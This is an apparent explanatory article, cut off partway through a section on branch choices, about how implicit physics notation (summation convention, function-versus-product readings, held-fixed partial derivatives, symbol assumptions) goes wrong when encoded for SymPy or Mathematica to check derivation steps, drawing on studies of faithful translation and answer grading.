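# Translating informal physics notation into computer algebra input

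## What a physics equation leaves unsaid and what the software needs

A computer algebra system manipulates mathematical expressions symbolically. For example, it can differentiate sin x and return the formula cos x instead of a number. Two widely used systems are SymPy, a free Python library that Ondřej Čertík started in 2005, and Mathematica, a commercial product from Wolfram. Physicists use these systems to do long calculations and to check existing ones. To check one step of a derivation, a translator (a person or a language model) writes an input, called the encoding, that is supposed to state the same claim as the step. The system then determines whether the two sides of the claim agree.

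A printed equation holds less information than a computer algebra system needs. Most physicists typeset their formulas in LaTeX, and as Greiner-Petter observes in *Making Presentation Math Computable* (2022), LaTeX records only how a formula looks, while a computer algebra system accepts no ambiguous input. A human reader infers from context, mostly without noticing, that one letter is an operator, another is a positive number, and two matching indices mean a sum. The translator has to state each of these choices explicitly, and any of them can turn the step into a different claim.

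Translating physics notation for software was long a chore for individual researchers. It matters more now because language models write long derivations, and nobody wants to check them all by hand. A popular remedy is to translate each step of the model's reasoning into formal language and have a program check it. Much of that work uses Lean, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a theorem only with a complete formal proof), but some pipelines have a model write SymPy scripts instead. The result of the check then depends on a translation that perhaps no physicist has read.

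### A sum equal to 3 and a function equal to 1

The Kronecker delta, δ_ij, is 1 when its two indices are equal and 0 when they differ. Now give both indices the same letter. In tensor calculations a letter that appears twice in a term usually stands for a sum over all its values (the summation convention, which authors rarely restate), so in three dimensions

δ_ii = δ_11 + δ_22 + δ_33 = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

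MathWorld's *Kronecker Delta*, an entry in Wolfram's online mathematics encyclopedia, lists this identity for three-space.

SymPy has a function of the same name. According to SymPy's documentation, it takes two integers and returns 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not, and one of the documented examples is `KroneckerDelta(i, i)`, with the result 1. No sum takes place. The letter i stands for one unspecified integer, which certainly equals itself. Mathematica's function has the same meaning: Wolfram's *KroneckerDelta* defines it as 1 if all the arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. (The MathWorld entry names this very function a few lines above δ_ii = 3. A reader who typed the one to confirm the other would get a mismatch.)

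Suppose a translator copies δ_ii literally as `KroneckerDelta(i, i)`, and the check subtracts the right-hand side and tests whether the result is zero. The outcomes below come from hand arithmetic using the documented value, not from running the program.

| Claim on the page, in three dimensions | Is it true? | Difference in the encoding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_ii = 1 | no | 1 − 1 = 0 | passes |
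| δ_ii = 3 | yes | 1 − 3 = −2 | fails |
| δ_ii = 2 | no | 1 − 2 = −1 | fails |

SymPy accepts the wrong claim and rejects the right one, even though it has no bug. The expression `Sum(KroneckerDelta(i, i), (i, 1, 3))` encodes what the physicist meant, which is a sum of three ones. To write it, the translator had to supply a summation sign and both of its limits, none of which appear in δ_ii.

### Faithful encodings, and how they fail

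An encoding is faithful if it means the same thing as the original step, whether that step is true or false. A faithful encoding of a wrong step is therefore a false statement. The translator must preserve the error, which is especially important when the purpose is to catch mistakes.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a small example from translation into Lean. From a > b and b > c it follows that a > c. Somebody now changes the conclusion to c > a. The faithful translation is the false statement that a > b and b > c together imply c > a, and a translator who tidies it back into a true one has ruined the check. The same paper, which goes on to measure how often automatic translators do this, supplies names for the ways in which a translation can go wrong:

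- **Error induction:** a correct step becomes a false statement, so the check fails.
- **Silent correction:** a wrong step becomes a true statement, so the check passes.
- **Semantic drift:** the encoding has the same truth value as the step but says something else.

In the table, the failure of δ_ii = 3 is error induction. The pass for δ_ii = 1 is a silent correction, because the translation turned a false claim about a sum into a true claim about a single value. The term applies even if nobody noticed the error or meant to fix it.

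The row for δ_ii = 2 is semantic drift, and it is the one most likely to mislead somebody testing the set-up. The check correctly rejects the claim, but for the wrong reason, because the software evaluates δ_ii as 1 when the correct value is 3. The same happens for every wrong value except 1, which it accepts. A careful person could test δ_ii = 0, 2, 4 and 17, see all four fail, and conclude that the encoding works.

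A translation can also drift from the physicist's meaning and still correctly pass a check. The Levi-Civita symbol ε_ijk is 1 for even permutations of its indices, −1 for odd ones, and 0 whenever an index repeats. SymPy's documentation gives the value of `LeviCivita(i, j, i)` as 0. A physicist who writes ε_iji = 0 means that the sum over i is zero, but the SymPy expression represents only one term of that sum. The difference happens to do no harm here, because every term is zero and so the sum is too.

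Cornish and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a translator turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1. Its verdicts would all be right, but the translations would keep none of the steps' content. Nobody would build such a translator on purpose, since it would have to know the answers in advance, but it is easy to make a milder version of the same mistake. A translator who encodes δ_ii = 3 as 3 = 3 has already done the sum, so the program can't check it.

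Ernest Davis met the same problem when he considered formal verification for elementary physics. In *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, Davis (2018) asks that translation involve as little implicit reasoning as possible, so that the machine can verify the reasoning. He tried this on an old puzzle about a bird that flies back and forth between two approaching trains. The phrase "flies back and forth" became two dense logical axioms, and the whole formalisation took him some hours to get right, even with thirty years of practice. The translator cannot avoid interpretation by copying symbols one by one, as δ_ii shows, but can write the interpretation down where somebody can inspect it, as with the explicit `Sum`.

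### What the program stores

A computer algebra system keeps a formula as an expression tree, the nested structure of its operations and symbols. SymPy's *Advanced Expression Manipulation*, a chapter of the official tutorial, takes x² + xy as its example. The function `srepr` prints the stored form:

`Add(Pow(Symbol('x'), Integer(2)), Mul(Symbol('x'), Symbol('y')))`

The tree for x² + xy has an addition at the top, with two branches: the power x² and the product x times y. The symbols and the integer 2 are the leaves. The tree may differ from both what the translator typed and what appears on the screen. SymPy has no node for subtraction or division, so it stores x − y as x plus −1 times y, and 1/y as y to the power −1. It prints `1 + x` as `x + 1`. If a manipulation behaves strangely, SymPy's advice is to suspect that the stored object differs from the one the user had in mind.

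An expression tree contains only what someone entered, so a convention stated in the first chapter of a textbook has no node. SymPy treats the repeated letter in δ_ii as the same symbol in two argument slots, not as an instruction to sum over it.

The user must also create each symbol before using it. In a fresh session, typing `x + 1` produces an error because x does not yet exist. A symbol has a name and a set of assumptions, which are declared properties, such as real or positive, that allow certain simplifications. The name carries no assumptions, so calling a symbol `hbar` does not make it positive or constant. SymPy treats a symbol with no declared assumptions as complex. The paper *SymPy* (2017), which describes the system's design, illustrates this with √(t²), which stays unchanged for a plain t but becomes t if the user creates the symbol with `positive=True`.

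Treating undeclared symbols as complex is a sensible default for a mathematician, but it can mislead a physicist. Take the step √(ω²) = ω, where ω is a frequency and physicists take it to be positive. If the translator doesn't declare ω positive, the encoded equation covers every complex ω. It fails at ω = −1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The missing declaration has made a correct step false, which is an example of error induction. The Lean translations that Cornish and colleagues study include such premises in the statement itself ("a, b, c are real numbers, a > b, ..."). In a SymPy script, they appear in the line that creates the symbols, which may be far from the equation under test.

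### Evaluation before the check begins

SymPy also rewrites many expressions as it constructs them. It stores `x + x` as `2*x`, so the top of the tree is a multiplication even though the translator asked for an addition. SymPy's glossary calls this automatic simplification and distinguishes it from manual simplification, which the user requests. Python can also change an expression before SymPy receives it. SymPy's *Gotchas*, another tutorial chapter, points out that Python evaluates `1/2` as the decimal 0.5, so `x + 1/2` becomes `x + 0.5`, and a user who wants the exact fraction has to write `Rational(1, 2)`.

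This is mostly a convenience, but in the delta example it removes the evidence of a missing sum. The translator types `KroneckerDelta(i, i)` and the program keeps only the integer 1, so a later stage has no delta or index to detect. Somebody who looks at the difference after a failed check finds −2 and would have to go back to the script's source code to see where it came from.

Users can partly hold evaluation back. `Add(x, x, evaluate=False)` stays as x + x, but only until the next operation, so adding another x gives `3*x`. The wrapper `UnevaluatedExpr` lasts longer. In an example from SymPy's tutorial, `x*UnevaluatedExpr(1/x)` remains x times 1/x until the user calls `doit()`. Holding evaluation back is useful when the step being checked is itself a cancellation. If both sides have already been simplified to 1 on input, the check compares 1 with 1 and doesn't test what happens at x =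 0.

### Testing whether two sides are equal

The equals sign on the page has no single counterpart in SymPy. In Python, `=` assigns a value to a name. `==` tests structural equality, meaning that two expression trees are identical. SymPy's example, `(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1`, returns False because one tree is a power and the other is a sum of three terms. `Eq(x + 1, 4)` creates an equation object without deciding whether it is true, which is useful when the equation is a condition to solve.

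A physicist checking a step nearly always wants mathematical equality, meaning that the two sides have the same value for every allowed value of the symbols. The usual test is to subtract one side from the other and simplify. Subtracting x² + 2x + 1 from (x + 1)² gives 0, so the two are equal, while subtracting x² − 2x + 1 gives 4x, so those two are not.

A True from `==` shows that two expressions are equal, because identical expression trees have identical values, but a False is very little evidence that they differ. A script that relies on `==` will therefore reject correct steps even when the encoding is faithful. This isn't error induction, because the encoded statement is true and the test can't detect that.

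Subtracting and simplifying is much better, but it also has limits. `simplify` tries a collection of routines and heuristics, and *SymPy* stresses that simplification is not a rigorously defined mathematical operation. It is also a theorem that no method can determine in every case whether two symbolic expressions are identically equal. A check can therefore end in "could not decide" as well as pass or fail.

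A step passes if the remainder is 0 and fails if it is something like −2 or 4x, which equals 4 at x = 1. But the remainder may also be a long expression that equals zero and that `simplify` failed to reduce. Integrals often cause this. When SymPy cannot compute an integral, as with that of x to the power x, it returns it unevaluated, and a step that depends on it may leave a remainder whether or not the physics is right.

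The Lean set-up of Cornish and colleagues distinguishes these cases. Their prover can prove the statement, prove its negation, or do neither, for instance because time ran out. Failing to prove a statement never counts as refuting it. By contrast, a SymPy script that reports a pass if the remainder is zero and a fail otherwise records each undecided case as an error in the derivation.

Numerical evaluation can help with some of the undecided cases. SymPy's `equals` method evaluates two expressions at random points and confirms, for instance, that cos²x − sin²x equals cos 2x. *Development Tips*, a page on SymPy's wiki, recommends trying `expr.equals(0)` when an expression looks like zero and `simplify` can't show it. A difference plainly larger than rounding error at one permitted point disproves the encoded claim, but agreement at many points only makes the claim likely.

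All of this tests only the encoded claim. For `KroneckerDelta(i, i)` minus 3, the remainder is −2, which is clearly not zero, but that result is about the wrong statement. Greiner-Petter translated a large library of published formulas for computer algebra systems, assuming that they should hold there too. When one failed, he considered three possible sources of error: the equation, the translation and the system itself. He found errors of more than one kind, including sign errors in the library and faults in Mathematica and in Maple, another commercial system. A failed check at least prompts someone to investigate, whereas after a silent correction the check passes and the wrong step stays in the derivation.

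## Deciding what each symbol means

A LaTeX file doesn't record whether f(x) means a function f applied to x or a number f multiplied by x. If f is a number, f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) is true by the distributive law. If f is a function, the equation is usually false. For example, if f squares its input and a = b = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. A translator who encodes a function f as a plain symbol therefore silently corrects a common algebra mistake by turning it into a true statement.

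A good deal of physics notation has the same problem:

| Typeset | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| f(x) | f applied to x; f times x |
| Z* | the complex conjugate of Z; a label, as in the effective mass m*; to a naive program, a power |
| x̂ | a unit vector; an operator |
| A² | A squared; the second component of a vector A |
| x′ | the derivative of x; the position in another frame |
| Δu | the Laplacian of u; the change in u |
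| ab | a times b; one quantity with a two-letter name |

Even specialists disagree about some symbols. *Neural Machine Translation for Mathematical Formulae* (Petersen, Schubotz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (x)_n. The mathematician Leo Pochhammer used it for a binomial coefficient. In work on special functions it means the rising product x(x + 1)…(x + n − 1), and in statistics it usually means the falling product x(x − 1)…(x − n + 1). For x = 5 and n = 2, the three readings give 10, 30 and 20.

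One meaning can also have several notations. *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes differential equations. The model may write the same Laplacian as ∇²u, as Δu or as a sum of two second derivatives. The system rewrites every proposal in one standard form before scoring it.

### SymPy's LaTeX parsers

A parser turns a string of characters into an expression tree. SymPy's parser for typeset formulas is the function `parse_latex`. The Physics Derivation Graph, a project that aims to convert the mathematics in physics papers into an unambiguous form, tried the function on notation that physicists use. The project's blog post *parsing latex using Sympy* (2020) reports three inputs that parsed correctly: the equation a = b, a partial time derivative of ψ(r, t), and a definite integral of f(x).

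The equation `\mathcal{H} = 5` raised an exception, stopping the program with an error. Physicists use this script H for a Hamiltonian density or a Hilbert space, among other things. The parser misread the quantum-mechanical bra in ⟨α| = 1 without raising an exception. The post also lists the vector equation **a** = **g**t and the conjugate in ZZ* = 5 as misread, and mentions no exception for either. The author knew of no SymPy notation for unit vectors that the parser could have produced for hats.

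An exception is better than a silent misreading, because the translator knows at once that something is wrong and can write the encoding by hand. After a silent misreading, the script checks a different equation from the original.

SymPy's official documentation, *Parsing*, still calls LaTeX parsing experimental and describes two parsers. The default one, built with a tool called ANTLR, may parse only part of an expression without giving a warning. Given `x -`, it returns x. If a long formula breaks across two lines after a minus sign and the translator passes only the first line, the parser can drop the minus sign, and the script continues with only part of the formula. The option `strict=True` makes this parser raise an exception for invalid LaTeX, but users have to turn it on.

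The newer parser, Lark, raises an exception for `x -`. It can also report that f(x) is ambiguous, or return every possible reading. It accepts bras and kets (though the documentation swaps their names) and reads a bar over z as complex conjugation. The SymPy developers intend it to replace the default parser eventually, but it doesn't yet support matrices, partial derivatives, higher-order derivatives or double integrals. The default parser could already read ∂ψ/∂t in 2020, so a physicist who switches to Lark for its warnings loses that notation.

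Ambiguity was still an open problem in February 2026, when Mozacu (2026), in *[GSoC 2026] Improve the Lark-based LaTeX parser*, a student proposing a summer project, wrote to SymPy's mailing list. She listed f(x) and dx as unresolved cases, since dx can be a differential or a product, and suggested keeping all the candidate parse trees and choosing the most consistent one. Aaron Meurer, a SymPy developer, replied that the parser should aim for consistent, deterministic results, since language models can already do loose translation pretty well. Determinism doesn't make a reading correct, but it helps with checking, because the same string always gets the same reading and a user can learn which readings to distrust.

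The same documentation covers `parse_expr`, which reads plain typed text instead of LaTeX. With its optional rules for omitted multiplication signs and brackets, it can read `sin 2x` correctly as sin(2x). If the user applies those rules in the wrong order, the result is x·sin(2).

### Declaring the symbols first

A translator may need information from outside the formula to decide what a symbol means. In *tests for parsing Latex input to Sympy*, a discussion on the same mailing list, Ben (2020), the person behind the Physics Derivation Graph, listed some places to look: the rest of the formula, other formulas in the paper, the surrounding text, related papers, and what is statistically likely across the whole literature. David Bailey, another participant, suggested letting users give the parser hints. A user could declare that superscripts are tensor indices and not powers, or list the multi-letter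 names in use so that the parser wouldn't read sin(x) as s times i times n(x).

A few months later, the Physics Derivation Graph project settled on a rule for formulas that stay ambiguous. Its *plan of record for parsing Latex expressions* (2020) is to try a different version of the grammar and, if the formula is still ambiguous, show the options to the user. The second step doesn't work for a bulk collection of papers because there is no user to ask, a limitation acknowledged in the plan.

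Some recent projects avoid the problem by asking for symbols to be declared in advance. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of problems in condensed matter theory, grades LaTeX answers by converting them to SymPy. Problem writers must list the parameters, variables and functions expected in the answer and define each one in the question. The instructions forbid the model to introduce new ones.

*fieldsmith* (Mirkov, 2026) applies the same idea to derivations. In this Python library, built on SymPy, the user declares the fields, parameters and spacetime before entering a Lagrangian in LaTeX index notation. The LaTeX looks like ordinary physics notation, but the declarations settle most of what a general parser would have to guess. A user can still declare something wrongly, but the mistake is then in a short list at the top of the script, where a reader can find it. For calculations outside its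 scope, the library is designed to stop with an explicit "not implemented" error instead of returning a doubtful answer.

### LaCASt and the NIST formula library

The largest tests of automatic translation used formulas whose authors had already marked up the meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference work and the library that Greiner-Petter translated. Its editors write formulas in semantic LaTeX, which has special commands for particular mathematical functions. Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions*, show the difference for a Jacobi polynomial. With a plain x as its argument, the three forms are:

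- Ordinary LaTeX: `P_n^{(\alpha,\beta)}(x)`
- Semantic LaTeX: `\JacobiP{\alpha}{\beta}{n}@{x}`
- Maple: `JacobiP(n,alpha,beta,x)`

In the first line, P could be a probability or a pressure. The second line names the function and separates its arguments, so a program can translate it by rule. The team's translator, LaCASt, translated 58.8% of the formulas in the 2018 study (2,405 expressions) into Maple. The study's formulas came from a hand-picked part of the library. On the whole library, the same version translated only 31.6%.

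Two computer algebra systems can define the same function differently. The arccotangent of −1/2 is about 2.03 in Maple and about −1.11 in Mathematica, because the function has many possible values and the systems use different branches. Both choices are valid, but a formula that is correct with one can be false with the other.

In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) extended LaCASt to Mathematica and ran it on the entire library. They split 9,977 formulas into 10,930 separate claims and filtered out 4,307 they could not sensibly test, including formulas with no semantic commands and those containing ellipses or approximations. For each claim LaCASt could translate, they tried simplifying it first and, if that didn't settle it, checked it with a set of test values.

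| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Claims left to test | 6,623 | 6,623 |
| Translated | 4,713 (71%) | 4,114 (62%) |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,235 | 1,084 |
| Confirmed at test values | 784 | 698 |

The two kinds of confirmation together cover about 43% of the translated claims in each system. Mathematica confirmed about 18% of all 10,930 claims. The formulas are mostly correct, so the low figure is largely due to problems in translation and testing. In Mathematica, 1,784 claims failed at one or more test values, mainly because of missing conditions and branch choices. LaCASt reported errors in correct formulas because it tested them at values where they don't apply.

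Some failures did expose real errors, such as the sign errors mentioned earlier. One of these, in a formula for a Legendre function, also appeared in the printed handbook, and the editors corrected it in 2017. Another error was in the markup. A group of formulas defined their own P_k(a) and Q_k(a). Although the editors had a semantic command for every function, they marked these as Legendre functions, and the mistake remained from the first version in 2010 until 2020.

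Maple's simplifier returned 0 for a derivative that is not zero. Mathematica correctly evaluated an expression containing an integral when the inputs were 3/2, but crashed when they were 1.5. Wolfram fixed the crash in version 12.2.

The most instructive case is a claim that passed. Formula 1.4.8 in the library states that the second derivative is the derivative of the derivative:

d²f/dx² = d/dx (df/dx).

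The page has f instead of f(x) because readers know that f depends on x. LaCASt read f as a variable and produced `D[f, {x, 2}] == D[D[f, x], x]`. In Mathematica, a plain symbol f doesn't depend on x, so its derivative is zero, and the check reduced to 0 = 0. This mistranslation is an example of the semantic drift described in the previous section. Greiner-Petter and colleagues count the result as a false positive even though the formula is true.

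The same encoding would hide errors. If the page had given the second derivative as seven times the derivative of the derivative, the check would have compared 0 with 7 × 0 and passed. Any claim in which every term contains a derivative of f becomes 0 = 0. Writing `f[x]` in Mathematica, or creating f as a `Function` and writing `f(x)` in SymPy, fixes this.

### Learning the translation from examples

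Petersen and colleagues trained a neural network to do the translation without hand-written rules. They collected 307,672 formulas from a Wolfram website, used Mathematica to export each one to LaTeX, and trained the network to recover the original from the LaTeX. On formulas held back from training, the network's output matched the original symbol for symbol in 95.1% of cases, compared with 2.7% for Mathematica's own LaTeX importer.

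Mathematica does badly at reading its own exports because the export loses information. For example, it exports the function `DiracDelta` as `\delta`, then imports `\delta` as an ordinary Greek letter. The network learned to infer the missing meaning from the rest of the formula.

The network couldn't always tell what a symbol meant. One test formula contained Q_4^9(z), which the network read as a regularised gamma function. The original was a Legendre function whose Mathematica form has an extra argument, 3, that the LaTeX doesn't show. Probably no reader, human or machine, could have recovered the 3 from the formula alone.

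The 95.1% applies to LaTeX in a single machine-generated style. When Petersen and colleagues tested the network on 100 formulas from the DLMF, it translated 5 correctly. Of the other 95, 71 contained symbols outside its vocabulary. Without those, its score was 5 out of 29, or 17%. LaCASt reached 56% on the same 100 formulas, but it started from the semantic version, so its score and the network's measure different tasks.

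These figures are several years old, and current language models are much stronger than that network, but the reasons for the difficulty remain. A physics paper has no semantic commands. Its author introduces letters as needed, so H can be the Hamiltonian in one section and the magnetic field in another, and the definition may be in a sentence two pages earlier. The network did not use the surrounding text. LaCASt's commands would not help much with a wavefunction or a Lagrangian either, because they name standard functions, and a wavefunction is a generic function like the f in formula 1.4.8. LaCASt misread f mostly in the DLMF's first three chapters, where generic functions are common.

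In *MioFFAn*, Sibuet, Saggion and Rossi (2026) present a tool for adding this information to papers by hand. An annotator selects a formula, describes each symbol, highlights the text that supports the description, and then writes the code for a computer algebra system. The tool records what is always true of a symbol, such as that u is a vector, separately from what is true in one place, such as that u is transposed. They built it because examples of correct translations are scarce. One earlier dataset they cite has only about 300 expressions, and they say such collections often leave out complex ones.

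### Correct answers that a grader rejects

Notation also causes trouble when both sides of a comparison come from LaTeX. A grader for a language model's answers often converts the reference answer and the model's answer to SymPy and tests whether they agree. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, print three cases in which such a grader rejected a correct answer:

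- The reference was −4ni with an upright i, and the model wrote −4in with an italic one.
- The reference used n as the variable in an infinite product and introduced the formula with a few words of English. The model used m and gave only the formula.
- Both answers gave the same probability density, but they arranged the factors differently and phrased the conditions on the variables differently.

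The paper attributes the mismatch partly to the different order of the symbols. That can't fully explain the −4ni case, since SymPy by default puts the factors of an ordinary product into a standard order. The upright i is a more likely cause. If the parser reads one i as the imaginary unit and the other as an ordinary letter, or breaks up the command for upright type, it produces two different expressions. The grader would then be right to reject them as unequal, even though the written answers are equivalent.

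Aggarwal and colleagues then collected 200 answers on which a SymPy-based grader called math-verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI language model. Math-verify had marked half of them equivalent, and o3 had marked the other half equivalent. Two human annotators agreed on the verdict for 168 answers, and o3's verdict matched theirs on 94% of those. This figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample contains only disagreements between the two graders.

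The printed cases are all false rejections, but the counts imply that the full sample contains about as many false passes. The annotators judged 93 of the 168 pairs not equivalent and the other 75 equivalent. Since o3 was wrong about only 10 pairs, math-verify must have accepted at least 83 answers that did not match the reference and rejected at least 65 that did. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so these counts don't show which mistake is more common in practice.

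### One letter for two functions

Better parsing would fix most of the cases so far. It would not help with notation that physicists use loosely on purpose, such as giving a function and its Fourier transform the same letter. In

f(k) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ f(x) e^(−ikx) dx,

the f on the left is a different function from the f on the right, and the letter in the brackets is the only clue. In a computer algebra system the letter in the brackets is just an input. If the translator creates one function f, then f(k) is f(x) with k put in place of x, and the encoding claims that f is its own Fourier transform.

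Using the name `f` for both a function and its Fourier transform makes the two equal, which is false for most functions but true for a very common test case. Let f(x) = e^(−ax²/2) with a positive. Its transform is (1/√a) e^(−k²/(2a)). For a = 1 this is e^(−k²/2), which equals f(k), so someone who tested the encoding on this standard Gaussian would conclude that it works. For a = 4 the true transform is 1/2 at k = 0, but the encoding gives 1. Using two names, such as `f` and `f_hat`, removes the problem.

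Thermodynamics has a subtler ambiguity, in which one symbol stands for different functions. Physicists write the internal energy of a gas as U(S, V) when they treat it as a function of entropy and volume, and as U(T, V) when they use temperature and volume. They use U for the same physical quantity in both cases. In SymPy or Mathematica, however, U is a rule that turns two inputs into an output, and the two cases need different rules.

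For n moles of a monatomic ideal gas, with R the gas constant, they are

U(T, V) = (3/2) nRT and U(S, V) = C V^(−2/3) e^(2S/(3nR)),

where C is a constant for a fixed amount of gas. If a script defines a single function U by the first rule and then evaluates U(S, V), it gets (3/2) nRS, an energy proportional to the entropy. The translator should define two functions, and also state that they agree when S is the entropy of the gas at temperature T and volume V.

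### Derivatives with a variable held fixed

Thermodynamics books put a subscript on each partial derivative to show what stays constant. The subscript is part of the claim, as the two energy formulas show. At constant temperature, (3/2) nRT doesn't change with volume, so

(∂U/∂V)_T = 0.

At constant entropy, differentiating the second formula with respect to V brings down a factor of −2/3 and one power of 1/V:

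(∂U/∂V)_S = −(2/3) U/V = −(2/3)(3/2) nRT/V = −nRT/V = −P.

A gas that expands in thermal contact with its surroundings takes in heat and stays at the same temperature, whereas a gas that expands slowly in an insulated cylinder uses its own internal energy to do work.

Suppose a script stores U as `3*n*R*T/2`, with T a plain symbol, and the translator encodes both derivatives as `diff(U, V)`. Differentiation treats the other symbols as constants, so temperature is held constant even though nobody decided that it should be. The correct step (∂U/∂V)_S = −P then becomes 0 = −P and fails, while the incorrect step (∂U/∂V)_S = 0 becomes 0 = 0 and passes.

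One way to keep the subscript is to start from the formula whose variables include the one held fixed. Another is to convert with the chain rule:

(∂U/∂V)_S = (∂U/∂V)_T + (∂U/∂T)_V (∂T/∂V)_S.

For this gas, T is proportional to V^(−2/3) at constant entropy, so the last factor is −2T/(3V). The right-hand side is then 0 + (3/2) nR × (−2T/(3V)) = −nRT/V, which is −P again.

Losing the subscripts can even reverse a sign. The three variables of an ideal gas satisfy PV = nRT. Solving for each in turn and differentiating gives

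(∂P/∂V)_T = −nRT/V², (∂V/∂T)_P = nR/P, (∂T/∂P)_V = V/(nR).

Their product is

(−nRT/V²)(nR/P)(V/(nR)) = −nRT/(PV) = −1.

Students often expect the product to be +1 because the symbols look like fractions that cancel. A translator who encodes them as fractions, with plain symbols `dP`, `dV` and `dT`, makes the same mistake. SymPy cancels every symbol in `(dP/dV)*(dV/dT)*(dT/dP)` and returns 1. Checking the true claim that the product is −1 then gives a difference of 2, so the check fails, while a check of the false claim that it is +1 passes.

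The minus sign appears whenever an equation F(P, V, T) = 0 relates the three variables, not only for gases. In that case (∂P/∂V)_T = −F_V/F_P, where F_V is the derivative of F with respect to V, and the other two derivatives in the cycle have the same form. Multiplying them cancels the ratios and leaves three minus signs, so the product is −1. Four related variables would give four minus signs and a product of +1. The encoding with fractions also gives +1, so testing it on a four-variable example would not reveal the error.

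A faithful encoding of the three-variable case stores P, V and T as three separate formulas, differentiates each with respect to one variable, and multiplies the results. The product is −nRT/(PV), which the system will not reduce to −1 while P, V and T are independent symbols. With P = 2 and everything else equal to 1, for example, it is −1/2. The translator has to replace P with nRT/V before comparing the product with −1, since the gas law is a premise of the step.

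### Approximations written with an equals sign

Physicists often write sin θ = θ for a pendulum with a small swing, or √(1 + x) = 1 + x/2 when x is small. Taken literally, both equations are false. At θ = 1, for example, sin θ is about 0.84. If a translator copies the equals sign, a valid step will fail the check. LaCASt's creators filtered out formulas containing approximations because their method couldn't evaluate them, but a filter can't catch approximations written with an ordinary equals sign.

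The encoding needs to say how good the approximation is supposed to be. For √(1 + x) = 1 + x/2, the intended claim is usually that the error shrinks faster than x does, which a translator can test by taking a limit:

(√(1 + x) − 1 − x/2)/x → 0 as x → 0.

This is true. If someone forgot the factor of 1/2 and wrote √(1 + x) = 1 + x, the limit would be −1/2, so the check would catch the mistake. A looser encoding, which requires only that the two sides approach each other as x goes to zero, would accept both versions because both sides tend to 1.

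Numerical checks have a similar weakness. Greiner-Petter and colleagues counted the two sides of an equation as equal if they differed by less than 0.001. With that tolerance, sin θ = θ would pass as an exact identity at θ = 0.1, where the sides differ by about 0.00017. It fails at θ = 1/2, one of the values they used, where the difference is about 0.02.

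## Stating the assumptions and conventions the text leaves out

Even when a translator knows what every symbol stands for, the text usually leaves out some assumptions and conventions. The assumptions are facts, such as that r is positive, n is an integer, or the integral converges, and a translator can usually work them out from the physical situation. The conventions are choices of definition, such as where the 2π goes in a Fourier transform. No such choice is false, but the author and the software may have made different ones.

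### Real, positive, integer

A correct step can fail if a needed assumption is not declared, as with √(ω²) = ω in the first section. Declaring an unjustified assumption can let a wrong step pass, because the equation is then checked for only some of the values it should cover.

SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x only if the translator has declared x positive. The simplification is correct for a radius, which is never negative, but wrong for a coordinate when it is negative. For example, √(x²) is 3 when x = −3.

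The mistake is easy to make in electrostatics. A flat disc of radius R with uniform surface charge σ produces a field along its axis of

E = (σ/2ε₀) (x/√(x²) − x/√(x² + R²)),

where the disc sits at x = 0 and ε₀ is a constant. It is tempting to simplify the first term to 1, and in front of the disc that is correct. Behind it, at x = −R, the bracket should be −1 + 0.707 = −0.293, because the field points the other way. The simplified version gives 1 + 0.707 = 1.707. Now suppose a derivation claims the simplified formula for the whole axis and the translator has declared x positive. By SymPy's documented rule √(x²) becomes x, the difference is 0, and the false step passes. The right declaration for a coordinate is `real=True`. The root then equals |x|, and the difference doesn't vanish for negative x.

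SymPy's advice is to be as precise as possible about assumptions. The function `posify`, by contrast, replaces every symbol of undeclared sign, including coordinates, with a positive one. It is useful for tidying a formula but a bad idea when checking one.

Integers matter too. For a particle in a box of length L, the usual normalisation step is ∫ sin²(nπx/L) dx = L/2, with x running from 0 to L. For general n the integral is

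L/2 − L sin(2πn)/(4πn),

which is about 0.18 L at n = 1/4. If the translator leaves n undeclared, the correct step fails. Declaring n an integer makes the sine vanish, but this still includes n = 0, where the integral is 0 and not L/2. The faithful declaration is a positive integer.

### Where each system keeps its assumptions

In SymPy, assumptions are part of the symbol, so two symbols named x with different assumptions are different symbols. If one function in a script creates a plain x and another creates a positive x, subtracting one from the other doesn't give zero. The check on a correct step then fails, leaving a remainder that looks like x minus x on the screen.

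These declarations describe one symbol at a time, and physics often needs a relation between two. The potential of a charged spherical shell of radius R, at distance r from its centre, is proportional to

(1/(2rR)) (r + R − √((r − R)²)).

Outside the shell, the root is r − R and the whole expression is 1/r. Inside, the root is R − r and the expression is 1/R, a constant. Declaring r and R positive does not determine which case applies. A translator can specify the case by writing r = R + d for the outside and R = r + d for the inside, with d positive in both.

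Mathematica takes assumptions with each command, and a single assumption can relate several symbols. One example in Wolfram Research's *Refine* (2003) simplifies √(x² + 2xy + y²) under the condition x + y ≥ 0. Wolfram Research also notes that Mathematica treats any quantity in an algebraic inequality as real, so assuming x < 0 also assumes that x is real.

Conditions can also get lost. A user can wrap a calculation in `Assuming[x > 0, ...]`, but according to Wolfram Research's *Assuming* (2003), a command inside the wrapper ignores that condition if its own `Assumptions` option is set. The page's example simplifies √(x²y²) with x > 0 in the wrapper and y < 0 in the option. Both conditions together would give −xy, but with only y < 0 the system cannot replace √(x²) with x.

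Numerical checks depend on the same facts, because those facts determine which values to try. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems whose answers a program can check. At first they picked test inputs at random, which were often physically impossible. They then prompted the language model that wrote the problems to choose inputs within physical bounds.

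### Branches of roots and logarithms

Every nonzero number has two square roots. A computer algebra system returns only the principal root, but the other root is sometimes the physically correct one. For example, a light wave of frequency ω in a plasma has a wavenumber k given by k² = (ω² − ω_p²)/c², where ω_p is the plasma frequency. When ω is below ω_p, the right side is negative and can be written as −κ² with κ positive. Then k is either iκ, which is the principal root, or −iκ.

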